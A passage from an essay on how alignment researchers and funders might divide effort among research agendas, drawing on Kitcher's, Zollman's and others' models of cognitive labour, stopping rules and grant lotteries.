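Kitcher points out that a group of less high-minded researchers might do better. Suppose a successful agenda wins a prize, and everyone working on it has an equal chance of getting it. If all ten work on A, each has about a 4.9% chance. A researcher who moves to B alone has a 9% chance, so she should move, and others should follow until seven are on A and three on B, when nobody gains by switching. The group's chance of success is then 56.5%, almost as high as with the best split, although nobody was trying to help the group.

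Scientists compete for credit under the *priority rule*, which gives nearly all of it to the first person to make a discovery and very little to someone who makes the same discovery a month later. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens argues that this rule, though it seems harsh, is a good way to allocate effort among research programmes. A scientist who joins a crowded programme is unlikely to finish first, so she has a reason to consider a less crowded one.

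The priority rule has drawbacks. Felipe Romero argues in *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) that Kitcher and Strevens rely on strong assumptions about whether findings would hold up if others repeated the work, and that the rule discourages people from checking. This would be a serious problem in alignment research, where much of what people know about sparse autoencoders came from comparing promising results with simpler methods. Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, object that credit also depends on how news of a discovery spreads. If a scientist with few connections makes a discovery first, most people may still hear about it from someone else.

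Credit also works less well when nobody can recognise success. Kitcher assumes that once a method delivers an answer, everyone can tell whether it is correct. But researchers may not know for years whether an alignment agenda has succeeded, so they get credit for papers and benchmark scores instead. An agenda that produces these quickly can attract many researchers even if it has little chance of making advanced systems safe.

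According to *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*, scientists' coordination is neither planned nor explicit. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, replies that a good division of work also depends on institutions inside and outside science, not only on such an "invisible hand". Institutions seem to matter particularly in alignment, where a few companies control access to the most capable models.

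### Would it help to share less?

Researchers might also spread out because they haven't seen each other's results. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this with a model that economists had developed. The model could describe doctors choosing between an old drug that cures half of their patients and a new one that is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor prescribes the drug she thinks is better, then uses Bayes' rule to update her opinion based on her own results and those of the colleagues she talks to. If the new drug is better but every doctor gives up on it, nobody collects more evidence about it, so the mistake becomes permanent.

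In Zollman's 2007 simulations, the new drug is better, with a success rate of 50.1%. He found that a community can be more reliable when its members know less about their colleagues' results. If all the doctors share results with each other, an unlucky run can lead them all to abandon the new drug at once. If they are in a ring and each talks only to her two neighbours, some are likely to keep using it long enough to discover that it is better. Doctors in a ring settle on the better drug more often, but they take longer to do so.

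Stubbornness also keeps both options under study. Zollman (2009) found this when he gave some of his imaginary researchers extreme initial opinions, which take a lot of evidence to change. But when he combined extreme opinions with limited communication, the researchers stayed divided even after they had had plenty of time to learn which option was better.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's simulations with a wider range of settings. With ten doctors who each treat 1,000 patients per round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better drug worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. It also shrank as the community grew. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original success rates, the ring always found the better drug, and the fully connected group found it 99.12% of the time. But the ring took 1,977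 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group.

Less communication therefore helps only when there are few researchers, each collects little data at a time, and the options are nearly equal. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that it would be odd to respond to a shortage of good data by sharing less of it. They prefer to have some researchers keep investigating an option that looks worse, or to require more data before anyone accepts or rejects a theory. Both measures prevent a hasty consensus while letting everyone use all the evidence.

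In a later review, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) agrees that the value of diversity depends on how hard the problem is, and that preserving diversity delays consensus. He also cites several laboratory experiments in which limiting what people knew about each other's attempts sometimes improved the group's search for good solutions.

Parts of alignment research seem to fit the narrow range where isolation helps, since some agendas have only a few researchers and little data. But Zollman's doctors can see which patients recover, whereas alignment researchers mostly see how a method performs on proxy tasks. If those tasks mislead researchers about stronger systems, isolated researchers will still be misled, only more slowly. Secrecy can also benefit those who withhold results while harming everyone else. In a related model, a small group reads everyone else's results and publishes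 none of its own, as companies often do. The group's beliefs become more accurate because the others, who have less evidence, keep testing poor options for longer. It seems better to publish results and pay a few people to keep working on unpopular agendas.

### Followers and mavericks

In Kitcher's model, scientists choose between two known methods, and they know roughly how promising each is and how many people are using it. Kitcher defends this as an idealisation of judgements scientists already make, such as that too many people are using a method. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon thought the model left out too much. Weisberg describes their alternative in *Division of Cognitive Labor*, where each point in an imaginary landscape represents a research approach and its height represents how much anyone would learn by taking it. Scientists don't know the landscape in advance and have to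 explore it.

In 2009 Weisberg and Muldoon published simulations of two kinds of explorer. Followers preferred approaches close to those that had worked for others, while mavericks avoided anything others had already tried. The mavericks explored much more effectively, and adding a few of them to a population of followers helped the followers make progress too.

In 2015, Jason Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson identified errors behind this work's conclusions and argued that deliberately looking for untried approaches need not be the best strategy. They also argued that Weisberg and Muldoon had given no reason to divide the work between different kinds of explorer. In more complicated landscapes, they found reason to doubt that scientists benefit much from learning from each other.

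So the simulation is a weak reason to recruit contrarians. The broader idea that groups should try a variety of approaches to hard problems has better support, because it holds in many models of both kinds that Zollman reviewed. Their results differ much more on how to produce that variety.

### When spreading out is a mistake

Some agendas may need many people before they produce anything. Kitcher considers this in a second version of his model, in which the first few researchers achieve little, the next few achieve a lot, and the last few add little again:

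chance of success = p × (3x² − 2x³)

Here *x* is the number of researchers divided by the number the agenda needs to reach its full prospects. If A and B each need ten people, putting all ten on A gives a 50% chance of success, while putting six on A and four on B gives only 40%. If each needs only five, putting five on each gives 65%. A funder therefore has to judge how many people an agenda needs for a fair trial. Mathematical work may need only a few people, whereas experiments on the largest models take engineers and a lot of computing power.

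Researchers also have less incentive to spread out when an approach needs a minimum number of people. Suppose again that five people are enough, and that all ten are competing for the prize on A. Each has a 5% chance of winning, and one who moved to B alone would have only about 3%, so nobody moves. If three moved together, each would have a chance of about 6.5% and no reason to return. Kitcher suggests that laboratory heads can help, because their students follow them when they change direction.

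A deadline can also favour concentrating on one agenda. Time might be so short that each researcher in the original formula reduces the remaining chance of missing a workable solution by only 5% instead of 30%. Putting everyone on A would then give a 20% chance of success, against 18% for a six-four split, because the tenth person on A would still have plenty left to do.

Kitcher reaches a similar conclusion about choosing between two rival theories. Suppose one has a 60% chance of being true and the other 40%, and a true theory has a 50% chance of overcoming its present problems if enough people work on it. Suppose also that the community gains some amount if everyone works on the true theory and loses the same amount if everyone works on the false one. Dividing the work is better only if settling the question is worth more than 40% of that amount. The answer is worth less as the deadline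 gets closer, because there is less time to use it. However, researchers who don't know how much time they have may want to combine quick agendas with slow ones.

The models also assume that work on one agenda doesn't damage another. In alignment it can, for example when one group's training makes models' written reasoning less useful to another group's monitor. In the example with six researchers on A and four on B, the benefit of splitting the researchers disappears if work on B reduces A's chance of success by about a quarter. A funder who supports both agendas should therefore ask the researchers on each which work on the other agenda would make their own harder.

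Finally, diversity is supposed to be temporary. Kitcher is glad that the chemist Joseph Priestley and a few others gave the phlogiston theory every last chance, but most chemists had moved on. If no result could persuade a group to stop, its agenda may take up people and money long after it was worth exploring. This happened to Zollman's researchers who were both stubborn and isolated.

### Agreeing about what success would achieve

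One proposal from 2022 for resolving disagreements about alignment is that researchers first try to agree on whether an agenda, if it succeeded, would contribute meaningfully to aligning AGI. They could do this without agreeing on which agenda is most promising or most likely to succeed. Maya and Ruth might agree that a reliable test for deception would be valuable even though Maya thinks one is achievable and Ruth doesn't. They could then support some of the same work, or at least see which part of their disagreement an experiment might settle.

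The proposal's main argument is that experiments won't eliminate bad agendas if the agendas differ only in what they imply about AGI, which nobody can test yet. Someone can therefore make years of progress on an agenda without learning whether its basic assumptions are right.

Researchers would therefore spend some of their time examining these assumptions. They could write out each step from their results to a safer system. They could also ask outsiders to look for the weakest step, and involve an agenda's leading researchers only if the outsiders found a flaw that seemed serious. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has designed a sheet on which machine-learning researchers explain how their papers bear on existential risk. Researchers could use the same sheet to state their value assumptions, as Dung proposes, and to say in a sentence which concept of alignment they have in mind.

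Even this limited agreement may be hard to get, since experts in the O'Brien survey disagreed sharply about the importance of verifiable architectures when they were supposed to assume success. Success can also mean different things. Nearly everyone would agree that a complete understanding of neural networks would help, but they could still disagree about the value of an interpretability project that achieves a tenth of it. Researchers would have to specify a result before asking whether it would be useful.

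Critics of the proposal objected that judging an agenda's foundations takes years of experience, and that people with that experience would do more good by continuing their own research. One critic thought researchers should focus on whether evidence from weaker systems applies to AGI, because the answer would affect so many agendas. Another doubted that comparing agendas mattered much when funders had enough money for almost every plausible one. The proposal's author replied that researchers' time is also limited, since someone who spends three years on a hopeless agenda can't spend them on a better one.

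Examining the assumptions behind research agendas is risky if many people defer to a few respected critics, because one bad judgement could end a promising agenda. It would be safer to publish the criticisms and let funders reach their own conclusions.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

An agenda's supporters and critics are more likely to agree about what failure means if they discuss it before anyone has failed. In the example, A started with a 50% chance of being workable. If it is workable, six researchers have an 88% chance of finding the solution. If they find nothing, the chance that A is workable falls to about 11% by Bayes' rule. If B's four researchers also find nothing, its chance falls from 30% to about 9%. The two agendas are then almost equally promising, and a third that nobody has tried might be better than either.

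But suppose A's supporters had said at the start that six people would have only a 10% chance of success even if the agenda was sound. The same failure would then reduce the probability that A is sound only from 50% to 47%. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed in this way about MIRI's failed work on agents that accept shutdown, and neither could point to an earlier forecast of how much the researchers should have achieved.

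A stopping rule could therefore state a result, a date, the resources the researchers will have, and their estimate of the chance of getting the result if the agenda is sound. They should also say what they will do if they don't get it. For a sparse-circuits project, the result might be correctly predicting a safety-relevant behaviour in a model a hundred times larger. A low estimate would protect the researchers from harsh judgement if they failed, but it would also make the project less attractive to a funder, so they would have some reason to estimate honestly.

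A funder that stops an agenda could still keep one person from a group of six, and expand the group again if, for example, more capable models made a new kind of experiment possible. This would answer part of Feyerabend's worry about programmes that recover after people abandon them. Goodhart's law is a bigger problem, since researchers may start working towards whatever result they wrote down. This would be somewhat less likely if a critic of the agenda helped to choose the result.

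### Ranking, portfolios and lotteries

Most funders ask reviewers to score each proposal, then fund the highest-scoring ones until the money runs out. If the reviewers in the example scored each applicant by her own chance of success, everyone who proposed A would rank above everyone who proposed B. A funder with ten grants and at least ten applicants proposing A would fund only A. The promise scores in the O'Brien survey have the same limitation, because a ranking of research areas doesn't determine how much money the second-ranked area should get.

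A *portfolio* funder asks how much each new grant would add to those she has already made. In the example, she would give the first three grants to A and the fourth to B, ending with six for A and four for B. This is the natural way to apply Kitcher's model, but it requires estimates of how promising each agenda is, how quickly it responds to extra people, and whether it would fail for the same reasons as the others. People who disagree about agendas will also disagree about these estimates.

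Reviewers may not be able to rank good proposals reliably either. In 2018 Elizabeth Pier and colleagues reported an experiment in which 43 reviewers assessed 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Different reviewers' scores for the same application were no more similar than scores for different applications. This suggests that small differences in score between good proposals mean very little. The experiment doesn't show whether reviewers can recognise bad proposals, because all 25 applications had eventually won funding.

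This is the best argument for a *partial lottery*, in which reviewers reject the weak proposals, sometimes fund a few outstanding ones, and draw lots among the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council and Germany's Volkswagen Foundation have both used one for exploratory research. In models of grant competitions, applicants also spend less time on proposals under a partial lottery, since extra polish does less to improve their chances. When Liu and colleagues surveyed the New Zealand council's applicants, 63% of respondents accepted the lottery for these grants, but most said it hadn't changed how long they spent on their applications.

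A lottery doesn't necessarily produce a wider range of research. Suppose 40 proposals pass the first review, 34 for agenda A and six for agenda B, and the funder draws ten. On average she will fund 1.5 proposals for B, and she has a 15% chance of funding none. Some large public funders have a similar problem without using a lottery, because they set each field's budget in proportion to the number of applications it receives. Popular fields then get more money, which may attract more applicants. A funder who wants variety could hold a separate draw for each agenda, but she would have to decide how many grants each draw should award.

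Funders of alignment research already combine some of these methods. In 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals in 21 areas of technical AI safety and expected to spend about $40 million. Choosing the areas first ensures some variety among the applicants, but it also requires the funder to decide what counts as a separate area.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants for a small group of donors, asks several recommenders to estimate how valuable each additional dollar would be to each applicant. It deliberately favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that all of them moderately like. An area that divides experts, such as verifiable architectures, could therefore get money that it might not get if the fund averaged the recommenders' scores. But one enthusiast could also fund work that makes other agendas harder. The other recommenders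 therefore need a way to object to projects they expect to do harm, but expecting a project to fail should not be sufficient grounds for an objection.
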